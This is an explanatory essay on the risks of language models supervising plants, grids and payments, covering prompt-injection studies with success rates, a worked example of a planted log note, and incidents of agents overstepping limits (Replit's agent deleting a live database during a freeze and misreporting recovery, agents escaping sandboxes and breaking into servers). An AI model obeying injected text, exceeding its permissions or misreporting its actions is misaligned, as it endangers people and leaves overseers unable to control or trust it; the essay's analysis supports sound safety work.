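In July 2026, the Bank said that AI had increased the risk to financial stability, but its warning was mainly about problems other than language models running payments, lending or trading. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) lists a possible stock-market bubble, greater vulnerability to cyberattacks and the opaque debts of AI companies. A crash in AI shares could do great damage even if banks never let language models make payments.

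According to Payment Expert (2026), an April 2026 International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper on AI agents in payments predicts lower costs, faster transactions and better cash management, but describes adoption as experimental. It also warns that agents relying on similar models and signals could act in unison and put the system under stress. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, raised a similar concern in 2024. According to Hansen and Lee, it warned that if firms adopt similar AI tools, their trades may become more closely correlated.

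These are warnings about what could happen. The authorities have no recorded failures by language models in payments or trading to learn from, and experiments so far have produced conflicting results.

### Are existing limits enough?

Banks and exchanges already limit the size of orders, pause trading when prices move too fast and require people to approve unusual payments. These protections work well against a single bad command. If an invoice has three extra zeros, a payment limit blocks the payment whether a model or a clerk made the mistake. Limits can also cover an agent's total spending, which would have caught Knight Capital's many small orders.

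Transfer limits and human approval are weaker when many harmless-looking actions add up. Suppose two million of a bank's customers have agents, and each agent moves $5,000 out of the bank in the same hour. Every transfer is below a $10,000 limit, but together they total $10 billion. Human approval would be too slow, because 200 employees each checking one transfer every two minutes would need about two weeks of round-the-clock work to get through them all.

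Trading pauses have a similar weakness. A five-second pause helped to end the 2010 crash, but the language model in the heater experiment took 34 seconds on average to produce a command. Exchanges might need longer pauses to give such agents time to reconsider, and agents that had all read the same news might still return with the same orders. Hansen and Lee add that pauses help against panic but do much less when traders have a good reason to sell, such as a bank's shortage of capital.

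A bank could instead require agents to give a day's notice before moving large deposits, as some savings accounts already do. That would give managers and central banks time to respond. But it would also make the agents much less appealing to customers, and people who expected the rule might withdraw their money the day before it took effect.

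## Could the model act outside its orders?

In the leaking drum and the queue of payments, the models stayed within their limits but did their assigned jobs badly. A model can also do something that nobody in charge wanted. It may follow an instruction it finds in a log or an invoice, or it may do its assigned task by a method the operator had ruled out and then give a false account of what it did. Fixed logic has neither problem, because it doesn't treat its data as instructions and can only send the commands its programmers gave it.

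### How a log entry becomes an order

In a PI loop, a measurement enters a formula as a number in a fixed place, so a reading of, say, 63.1 °C can change the size of the correction but not the formula. A language model has no such separation, because the operator's instructions, the alarms, the manuals and the maintenance log all reach it as one sequence of tokens and go through the same calculation. Developers mark which text comes from the operator and train the model to give it priority, but this priority is only a learned tendency. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), a proposal for checking language models' commands to a power grid, describes separating data from instructions as an unsolved problem when both consist of tokens.

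Suppose the technician files the maintenance note mentioned earlier, "disregard high-level alarms until Friday", under the test rig's job number, and pump P-203A stops on Wednesday. The software that builds the model's prompt copies the text of the latest log entries but leaves out their job numbers. The prompt now contains one instruction to act on high levels and a more recent one not to.

Suppose that without the note, "start P-203B" has a score of 3 and "no action" a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model starts the pump 95 percent of the time. If the note raises the score of "no action" to 4, the model does nothing 73 percent of the time. Its answer is well formed and gives alarm maintenance as the reason. A rule-based checker would probably accept it, since doing nothing is usually permitted. The interlock shuts the plant down about 45 minutes after the pump failed.

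Nobody in this example meant any harm, but anyone whose writing ends up in the prompt could cause the same effect on purpose, without needing a password for the control system. That includes a contractor who fills in the log or a supplier whose manual the software looks up.

The model can't safely ignore every instruction in the log either. An entry might read "Do not start P-203B, the seal is leaking", and a model that disregarded it could cause a fire.

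### How often injected text works

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested prompt injection in industrial paperwork. Five models converted source documents into six kinds of record, including work orders based on sensor logs and technicians' notes. The researchers planted misleading text in the documents or at the end of the prompt, then searched each output for signs that the model had complied with it. The models complied in 65 percent of 3,000 trials. Three small open models did so 84 to 90 percent of the time, GPT-4o 56 percent and a version of Claude Sonnet 11 percent.

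Text inside a document worked 57 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for text at the end of the prompt. The models may give documents slightly less weight than direct requests, but text at the end of a prompt may also carry more weight simply because it comes last.

Crude commands to override its original instructions never worked on Claude. False corrections, which claim that a figure is wrong and supply another, worked on it 45 percent of the time and on GPT-4o every time. Across the five models, they succeeded in 97 percent of trials involving work orders. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like a normal part of the job. Real maintenance notes contain corrections, such as a warning that a gauge reads 5 percent too high, and a good supervisor should use them.

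Watson and colleagues used invented documents and tested no defences. Their models produced records rather than commands, but maintenance crews act on work orders, so a false one can still lead a crew to do the wrong work on the machinery.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which stronger models did much better at resisting attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models from 2025, which were acting as agents in areas such as finance, email and programming. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Attempts succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

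Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But attackers can try more than once. At a 0.5 percent success rate, 200 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Making that many attempts unnoticed through a plant's maintenance log would be much harder than making them in a contest.

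Agents that keep notes for later use have a further weakness, because a false entry can affect decisions long after it is added. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports attempts to insert entries intended to sabotage an agent's work. Pooled over five defensive set-ups, the attempts succeeded 1.3 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24.5 percent against GPT-5.5 and 39.9 percent against DeepSeek-v4. These figures count successful injections, not actual damage. They matter for plants because a supervisor that starts each decision with a fresh prompt needs a stored record of earlier events.

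The test closest to a real control room is *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which used a simulated nuclear power plant. Five copies of a model filled the posts of an operating crew, and an attacking model sent them messages, for example posing as a manager or a supplier. The attacker won if the plant lost any of its six critical safety functions.

When the researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four fairly small models, the attacks succeeded 8.7 to 12.1 percent of the time, least often against Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate test with new attacks that could adapt to the crew's replies, Haiku lost a safety function in 38 percent of sessions and GPT-5.4-mini in 24 percent. A plant owner who relied on the replayed attacks would have underestimated the danger and might have picked the more vulnerable of these two models.

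Ten added safeguards, such as requiring two crew members to agree on major actions, cut GPT-5.4-mini's losses from 27 to 20 percent, but Haiku's rose from 36 to 39 percent. The plant was a simple text simulation. People also fall for messages from false managers, and Lee and colleagues didn't test a human crew, so these results can't show whether models are easier to deceive than people.

### False readings and false sentences

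Conventional controllers also accept false data. At Buncefield, a gauge that stuck by accident misled the control room, and an attacker can falsify a sensor reading to make a PI loop respond wrongly. But engineers can calculate how much a false reading will change the loop's output, whereas a false sentence could lead a language model to issue any command available to it.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested both kinds of deception on a simulated local power grid with 26 solar installations. The installations' operators asked to feed in more electricity, and the controller had to keep the voltage from rising more than 5 percent above its normal level. In some cases, an attacker falsified the data from the solar equipment to make the voltage look lower. In others, the false data came with a note in which the company managing the solar units said no verification was necessary.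 In a third set, the grid's records contained an innocent mistake, such as listing a solar unit on the wrong one of three electrical phases.

The language models could check the data against independent electricity meters. Xia compared them with two ordinary programs, one that trusted the data and one that always followed a fixed checking procedure. The table shows how many unsafe requests ended with too high a voltage.

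| Controller | False readings (29 requests) | False readings and note (29) | Faulty records (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that trusts the data | 29 | 29 | 13 |
| Program that checks the meters | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The language models usually checked the meters without being told to. They faced 174 unsafe requests with false readings and no note, including some with a second, subtler kind of falsification, and none of their decisions pushed the voltage over the limit. This is an advantage over a controller that accepts whatever its usual sensors report.

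But the short checking program did equally well against false readings, and the note had no effect on it. With the note, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all of them at the solar units making the request, not where the voltage would rise most. When Xia added the checking procedure to the prompt, the note no longer led to any violations, although Sonnet and Opus made a few more mistakes with the faulty records. These counts are small, and each model saw each case only once per set-up, so the differences between models could be due to chance.

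The models' caution also led them to release less power than the checking program when requests were safe and the data was accurate. They released 68 to 76 percent of the power requested, compared with 87 percent for the program.

### Forbidden methods and false reports

An agent can also disobey without anyone misleading it. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI programming tools. He had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. It deleted a live database anyway, with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

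The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, but he recovered it himself. According to press reports in the AI Incident Database, he also claimed that the agent had invented more than 4,000 users. When asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked. This reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates an explanation of its behaviour in the same way as any other text.

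An agent typically proposes a step, reads the result and proposes another until the task appears complete. An instruction not to make changes is just more text in the prompt, so it makes those steps less likely but not impossible.

The facts of a similar case at Amazon are disputed. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business, let an AI programming agent called Kiro change a system. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and also reported a second outage involving AI tools.

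Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access rights, and says any programming tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the interruption as brief and limited to one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption and calls the report of a second outage entirely false. It sells Kiro and so has an interest in clearing it, but it doesn't say in its statement whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The company has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

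In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat such escapes as near misses. He thinks the break-ins were side effects of the agents pursuing another goal, not attempts to cause damage.

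None of these agents ran a plant, so the lesson for infrastructure is an inference. An agent told to avoid a shutdown might silence an alarm or widen a limit if it had access, because either step would keep the plant running for a while.

False reports could be just as harmful. If the agent reported that standby pump P-203B was running when it wasn't, operators might spend most of their 45 minutes looking for a different fault. A broken gauge can also mislead them, but the agent could add a convincing explanation. Engineers can reduce this risk by taking the record from the equipment rather than from the agent. The software at the Korean air-drying plant does this for setpoints by reading each one back after a change.

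An agent can carry out an attacker's task while also completing its own. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested prompt injection on robot agents, and in 12.5 percent of runs the agent completed both tasks. A monitor that checked only whether the agent had finished its own task would have reported those runs as successes.

### Are these just failures of permissions?

Amazon's defence is part of a broader objection that an agent can only do damage if someone gives it access it shouldn't have. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the security around OpenAI's agents was "extremely lax" and that the agents did what they were trained to do. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face break-in negligence.

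The objection is largely right about Replit. The company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. Had the databases been separate earlier, the agent could have ignored the freeze without touching Lemkin's live data. Engineers can therefore prevent this kind of damage without understanding why a model misbehaves.

Gizmodo accepts Amazon's point that a person could have made the same error, but points out that an AI agent made this one. Both points matter because permissions determine how much damage is possible and the model's behaviour determines how often it happens. A role with overly broad permissions might do no harm for years if everyone who uses it is careful.

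In a control room, tight permissions would prevent some of the worst outcomes. The model in the acetone plant had no command for changing a trip limit or bypassing an interlock, so no log entry could have made it do either. Permissions can also block a model's access to the internet and other plants, and let it read the maintenance log but not edit it.

A model supervising a plant needs some commands that are dangerous at the wrong moment. If pump P-203B starts leaking flammable liquid, the model has to be able to stop the pump. The same permission lets it stop P-203B while P-203A is broken, which would soon shut down the plant. Ordinary permissions specify who may stop a pump, but not whether stopping it is wise at that moment.

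Rafy gives an example from the power grid, in which someone tampers with a work order so that it instructs an agent to disconnect a heavily loaded line to clear a fault code. The agent's permissions would allow this because disconnecting a line is a routine command, but here it could overload other lines or cut off part of the network. A separate check on the command's likely consequences might stop it.

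Research on email agents gives a rough idea of how often missing permissions stop attacks when an agent has a broad job. Of about 127 failed attacks, *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) attributes only seven to a missing tool or permission and twelve to the agent asking its user for confirmation or further authorisation. The study notes that requiring approval for every risky action would disrupt automation. More restricted agents would presumably have blocked more attacks, but would have been less useful for handling email.

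Engineers could make permissions conditional. For example, they might let the model start P-203B only when P-203A has stopped, and stop P-203B only when one of its own alarms is active. Each condition blocks some wrong commands, but someone has to foresee the situation, and if they do, a fixed rule could often give the right command without a model. Engineers can't know in advance which permissions the model will need for faults that nobody foresaw.

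CISA and its partners would leave this authority mostly with people. In their guidance on AI in industrial plants, they list prompt injection among the risks and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, and they encourage plants to send data out to AI systems instead of giving those systems lasting access to the control network. Even with these limits, a misleading log entry could corrupt a model's advice to operators.

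## Could many sites fail at the same time?

A misleading log entry can affect only the plants whose software reads it, but a weakness in the model is present at every site that uses it, and a problem at the company that runs the model can affect all of them. This matters because infrastructure is built to cope with a few failures at a time. A power grid keeps enough generation in reserve to cover the sudden loss of a large station, and a waterworks can borrow pumps and crews from neighbouring waterworks that are still running.

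### The arithmetic of a shared cause

A common-cause failure happens when one cause disables several units that engineers had assumed would fail independently. The British flight-plan system and its backup failed this way because both ran the same code on the same flight plan.

The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers introduced in the 1970s, is a simple way to calculate the effect. It splits each unit's chance of failure, p, into two parts:

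p = (1 − β)·p + β·p

The first part covers failures that affect only one unit. The second covers failures with a shared cause, which the model assumes affect every unit at once. β is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause.

Suppose language models supervise 100 sites, and each site has a 0.001 chance per day of a wrong action. These numbers are purely illustrative. If the failures are independent (β = 0), the chance that ten sites fail on the same day is the number of ways to choose ten sites from 100, times the chance that those ten fail and the other 90 don't:

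1.7 × 10¹³ × 0.001¹⁰ × 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷

Counting days with more than ten failures adds almost nothing. Such a day would come about once in 170 trillion years.

If a tenth of each site's failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the chance of a shared failure is 0.0001 per day. All 100 sites would then fail together about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. This would happen about once in 270 years if β were 0.01, and about once in 5.5 years if β were 0.5.

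The average number of failures is the same with or without a shared cause. Each site takes a wrong action about once in 1,000 days, so the 100 sites take about 1,000 in 27 years. With β at 10 percent, about 100 of those happen on the same day. The owner of one site couldn't detect the difference from that site's record. Even a regulator who collected data from all 100 sites for ten years would have a 69 percent chance of seeing no shared failure.

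The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that either one site fails or all of them do. Real sites have different equipment and prompts, so a shared weakness would probably affect only some of them. Copies of one model also made different choices in the investment-fund experiment described earlier, even though their instructions were identical. But a partial failure can still cause a blackout, for example if a grid keeps reserves for the loss of two power stations and loses 20.

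### Would a second model help?

An operator could use a second model from another company, either at half the sites or as a check on the first. The benefit depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

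Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 2025 with a different measure. An operator who bought the two most accurate models on the market would therefore tend to get two that make similar mistakes.

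The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens, so it isn't an estimate of β. In a hypothetical example, a second model answers the same question as the first, and software stops the command if they disagree. If the second model is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the first, and picks one of three wrong commands at random, it will repeat about 3 percent of the first model's errors. But cases that are hard for one model are often hard for another. If the second model is wrong in 40 percent of the cases where the first is wrong, and picks the same wrong command in 60 percent of those, the check will miss 24 percent of the first model's errors. That is about seven times as many as with independent errors, but the check still catches about three-quarters.

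Some of the agreement Kim and colleagues found may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models can appear to share an error when both are right. However, the pattern also appeared in a task without an answer key. Twenty models rated how well job applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones.

They then simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the models' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so this isn't a pure measure of error, but it shows how similar the rankings can be even when 20 firms choose their models separately.

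None of these tests involved machinery. In the acetone plant, small models from different companies mostly failed on the same faults, though some of those faults may have had no solution.

### Outages and silent changes

Customers of a cloud model also depend on its supplier's servers. On 4 March 2026, some requests to OpenAI's models slowed down or failed for about 30 minutes. OpenAI (2026) explains that a protective mechanism had paused some of the software that assigns computers to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the queued changes ran all at once and took several groups of servers out of service. This resembles the integral windup described earlier.

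The outage affected several generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to the GPT-5 series. A plant that used one of these models as the backup for another could have lost both.

A short outage does little harm if the model only supervises. If each of 100 sites had a fault that needed the supervisor once a month, the chance of a new fault at any of them during a half-hour outage would be about 7 percent.

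A model that keeps answering but gives worse answers is harder to handle than one that stops answering. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16 percent at the peak on 31 August.

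A supervisor that decides every five minutes makes 12 requests an hour. If the bug had hit requests at random, about 88 of 100 sites would have received at least one degraded answer in the worst hour. But once a request had gone to a wrong server, later requests from the same user tended to go there too, so the bug might have affected closer to 16 sites, each for most of the hour. These figures count degraded answers, which would not necessarily have led to wrong commands.

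Another bug was in the software that finds the most probable tokens. It sometimes discarded the most probable one, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. In the earlier example, the bug could remove pump B, the right choice, and leave only the broken pump A, however low the engineer had set the temperature.

Anthropic's routine evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced that it had found the causes, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). A plant's engineers could have spent those weeks looking for a fault in their own equipment.

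Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were much less affected. On Amazon's service, the first bug affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two bugs didn't affect outside platforms. So spreading sites across several hosts would have helped in this case, even if they all ran the same model.

Suppliers also change models deliberately. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". An operator won't know to retest a model if the supplier doesn't announce the change.

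A model's retirement is easier to plan for, but it makes every customer switch at about the same time. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed all the older models from ChatGPT at once. VentureBeat reported that businesses connecting their own software to the models kept access for the time being. Plant equipment lasts so long that a plant would probably have to replace its model many times. If 100 sites changed to the same new model in the same month, they would all be inexperienced with it at the same time.

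### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order cut customers off from a leading model within hours. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

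The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) ("US orders Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its best AI models"). Willison (2026) sent the model a short greeting about once a minute that evening. It answered at 9:57 pm and returned an error at 9:59. The error message included an instruction to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order didn't cover.

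Customers were clearly affected, and a British minister said they included some in both the United States and Britain. Access through Anthropic's own services returned on 1 July, almost 19 days after the order. At one fault per site per month, 100 sites would have had about 60 faults in that time.

Switching to Opus 4.8 would have kept an automated system running, but its engineers might never have tested their prompts on that model. The restored Fable 5 was also slightly different, because Anthropic had added a filter that blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, so a company using Fable 5 to write control code might have received some of that code from the older model, although Anthropic said it would notify users when this happened.

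The model had been available for only three days, so few companies could have depended on it yet. A government might hesitate to suspend a model that thousands of plants already relied on, or might exempt those plants. But the reason for the suspension was unrelated to how well the model worked for customers, so no test at a plant could have predicted it.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies may need controls based on the nationality of a model's users. Even if the supplier could check everyone's nationality, a waterworks with a foreign engineer on the night shift could lose access for that shift.

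### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

The effect of OpenAI's later pause on customers is much less clear. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

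Read literally, the statement could cover customers' agents, because inference means running a trained model, and a model supervising a plant is doing inference with tool use. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes a pause in training, which would not in itself interrupt a customer's service.

OpenAI's earlier pauses suggest that the September one was also internal. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused some inference with its most advanced models in its research clusters. In August, it said it had paused training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026). Customers may well have kept their access in September, but this isn't established.

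OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, and lawmakers want companies to be able to pause models in public use. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A shutdown could stop a dangerous model quickly, but it could also leave every plant that used the model without its supervisor, so operators would need a fallback that works without notice.

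### When the model depends on what it controls

A cloud model needs electricity, a data centre and a telecommunications link. If the model helps run the power grid, a grid failure can disable it just when the grid's operators need it.

Suppose a storm brings down several power lines. Data centres have batteries and generators, so the model keeps running. But many mobile masts and network cabinets have batteries that last only a few hours. When those batteries run out, the control room loses its connection to the model. Recovery slows, more masts lose power, and repair crews become harder to reach. Card payments fail where shops have no power or connection, which makes it harder to buy fuel for generators. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which did not involve a language model, disrupted phones, payments and trains within hours.

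Average availability doesn't show whether outages will coincide with emergencies. A model that is reachable 99.9 percent of the time is unavailable for about nine hours a year. If those hours fell at random, one emergency in 1,000 would begin without the model. But if one grid emergency in four also cut the connection to the model, its yearly average might be almost the same.

Restarting a grid after a total blackout is the worst case. Most large power stations need outside electricity to start, so grid operators keep some that can start on their own. If the restart plan depended on a cloud model, and the model's connection depended on the grid, neither the grid nor the connection could be restored first.

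Using the same model in several sectors creates another link between them. If a grid operator, a phone company and a bank had all relied on Fable 5 to supervise their systems on 12 June, all three would have lost it on the same Friday evening. The phone company's engineers could normally help to restore the grid operator's lines, but that evening they would have been dealing with the loss of the model themselves. Limiting the model to advice would remove most of these circular dependencies, provided staff could still do the job without it.

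### Local models, pinned versions and ordinary software

A model that runs on a computer inside the plant avoids many of these problems. It doesn't need an outside connection, and a supplier can't silently change it or switch it off. If the plant has its own backup power, the model can keep working through a blackout. But 200 plants that install copies of the same local model still share its mistakes. Local models are often smaller, too, and the smallest model in the acetone plant did worst. And because the supplier can't change them remotely, each plant keeps a dangerous flaw until it installs the correction.

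Operators can also pin a version, meaning the supplier agrees to keep offering exactly the same model for a time. This prevents surprise upgrades and lets operators switch a few sites to a new version first. But the Claude bugs of 2025 were in the software that delivers the model, so customers got worse answers from the same version. A pinned version of Fable 5 would also have disappeared in June 2026 with all the others.

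Switching sites to a new model in stages works best for catching common faults. Suppose five of 100 sites try the model for 30 days, and it has a flaw that causes a wrong action at each site once in 1,000 days on average. The trial would have only a 14 percent chance of revealing the flaw. A trial held in summer would not reveal a flaw that appears only in an extreme cold spell.

The strongest counterargument is that infrastructure already depends on shared software and cloud services, as Microsoft's outage in November 2026 showed. Using different suppliers doesn't fully prevent simultaneous failures in conventional software either. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

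Replacing human operators with a language model would make control rooms more dependent on shared suppliers and more prone to shared mistakes, though neither problem is unique to language models. If one model replaced two hundred night-shift operators, a software update could change how every site responds to a low-pressure alarm, and a government order to the model's supplier could take it offline everywhere. The operators may have read the same textbook, but no single update or order to one company would affect them all.

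## Can human operators catch the model's mistakes?

A plant supervised by a language model could keep its night-shift operators to approve every command. The accelerator in Berkeley already requires such approval. Approval protects a plant only if the operator can recognise a bad command in time, and psychologists had reasons to doubt that long before language models existed.

### Bainbridge's argument

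In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make its operators' job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that operators used to practise every day and now rarely use. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has broken.

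Operators also lose their sense of the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring the plant has to work that out during the emergency.

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Writing down the readings doesn't solve this, because operators can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, operators have little basis for choosing which of its decisions to reject.

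Bainbridge wrote about automation that did routine work and left unusual faults to people. If a language model also handled unusual faults, operators would lose much of their remaining practice at diagnosis and would be needed mainly when the model was wrong.

### Wrong answers that read well

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool*, a 2026 paper on software security, divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. In the leaking-drum scenario, an operator who approved the harmful command would commit an error of commission, while one who overlooked the leak because the model hadn't mentioned it would commit an error of omission.

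A broken instrument often leaves clues, as at Buncefield, where the gauge showed a steady level while a pipeline was filling the tank. A language model's wrong plan can have the same format and tone as a right one, and it comes with reasons. In the leaking-drum scenario, a model's plan could include a harmful command to lower the level setpoint, justified by the true statement that the drum can't reach the current one.

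*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible than conventional automated advice. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no study that tested this directly. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) relies on the assumption that a well-written but wrong explanation misleads operators, and acknowledges that it didn't test this.

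Explanations can also help. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research suggesting that they reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out alone, but can increase it in other cases. An operator can easily check "Start P-203B because P-203A has stopped" against a flow reading. "Cut the feed because the reactor and the column are drifting out of balance" may take almost as long to check as to work out, so a busy operator is more likely to trust it.

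### How many mistakes do people catch?

None of the studies discussed here measured how often control-room operators, pilots or bank staff reject a language model's bad advice. The closest figures come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users for permission before it takes certain actions. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 percent of these requests. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably for safe commands.

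In a test reported by the developer blog Hyrax, people asked to approve commands stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic published its comparison to support a change that lets software approve most commands, so it had an interest in showing that human review is weak. A plant operator may also be more careful than a programmer, who can often undo a mistake. But operators get tired too, and a plant would need a far higher success rate to rely on their approval.

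Research on doctors gives a better idea of how wrong advice affects experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right (percent) | Correct ratings when it was wrong (percent) |
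|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. The suggestions were also categories on a standard scale rather than a language model's written arguments. Still, when the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. Inexperienced radiologists did much worse, which is a bad sign for plants that are losing experienced operators.

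Studies of language models in medicine have mixed results. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong. But *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations that found no sign of copying, as a classification program could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This suggests the doctors kept using their own judgement, though it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

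People can also reject good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. In a factory, an operator who wrongly rejects a model's advice to start a standby pump can cause the same shutdown as a model that omits that step.

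### A time budget for one alarm

Suppose the pump that returns liquid to the acetone plant's column fails, and the model needs an operator's approval before it starts the standby pump. The first two times below come from the tests by Vyas and Mercangöz. The others are assumptions about a practised operator who isn't busy with anything else.

| Step | Time taken (seconds) | Time since the pump failed |
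|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software confirms a fault | 120 | 2 min 0 s |
| Model writes a proposal | 8 | 2 min 8 s |
| Operator notices the alarm | 20 | 2 min 28 s |
| Operator reads the proposal | 30 | 2 min 58 s |
| Operator checks two instruments | 60 | 3 min 58 s |
| Operator decides | 20 | 4 min 18 s |
| Operator starts the standby pump | 10 | 4 min 28 s |

The plant stops just under seven minutes after the failure, so the operator has almost two and a half minutes to spare. But this margin depends on a fast model and a single alarm. If the same model tested its plan on a digital twin first, it would take 118 seconds on average instead of 8, and the operator would have about half a minute left. If the fault produced three proposals at once, the operator could properly review only two before the plant stopped.

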